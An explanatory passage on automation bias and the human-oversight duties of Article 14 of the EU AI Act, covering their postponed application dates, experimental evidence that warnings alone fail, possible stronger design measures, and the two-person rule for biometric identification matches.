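European law treats automation bias mainly as something to be aware of. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

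These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A monitor that checks a developer's own coding agents would probably fall into neither group, though companies may still adopt the standard.

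The experiments suggest that awareness alone would achieve little. The Berlin students knew the aid could fail, yet 80% of those who had only heard a warning overlooked its first miss. A 20-hour course did not solve the problem for the physicians either. Article 14 allows stronger measures, because it requires effective oversight and does not limit providers to warnings. A provider could hide the system's verdict until the overseer has given their own, or build planted cases into the product.

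The Act does require more than awareness for one use. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation keeps the second person from copying the first, but both can still copy the system, since each starts from the match it proposed.
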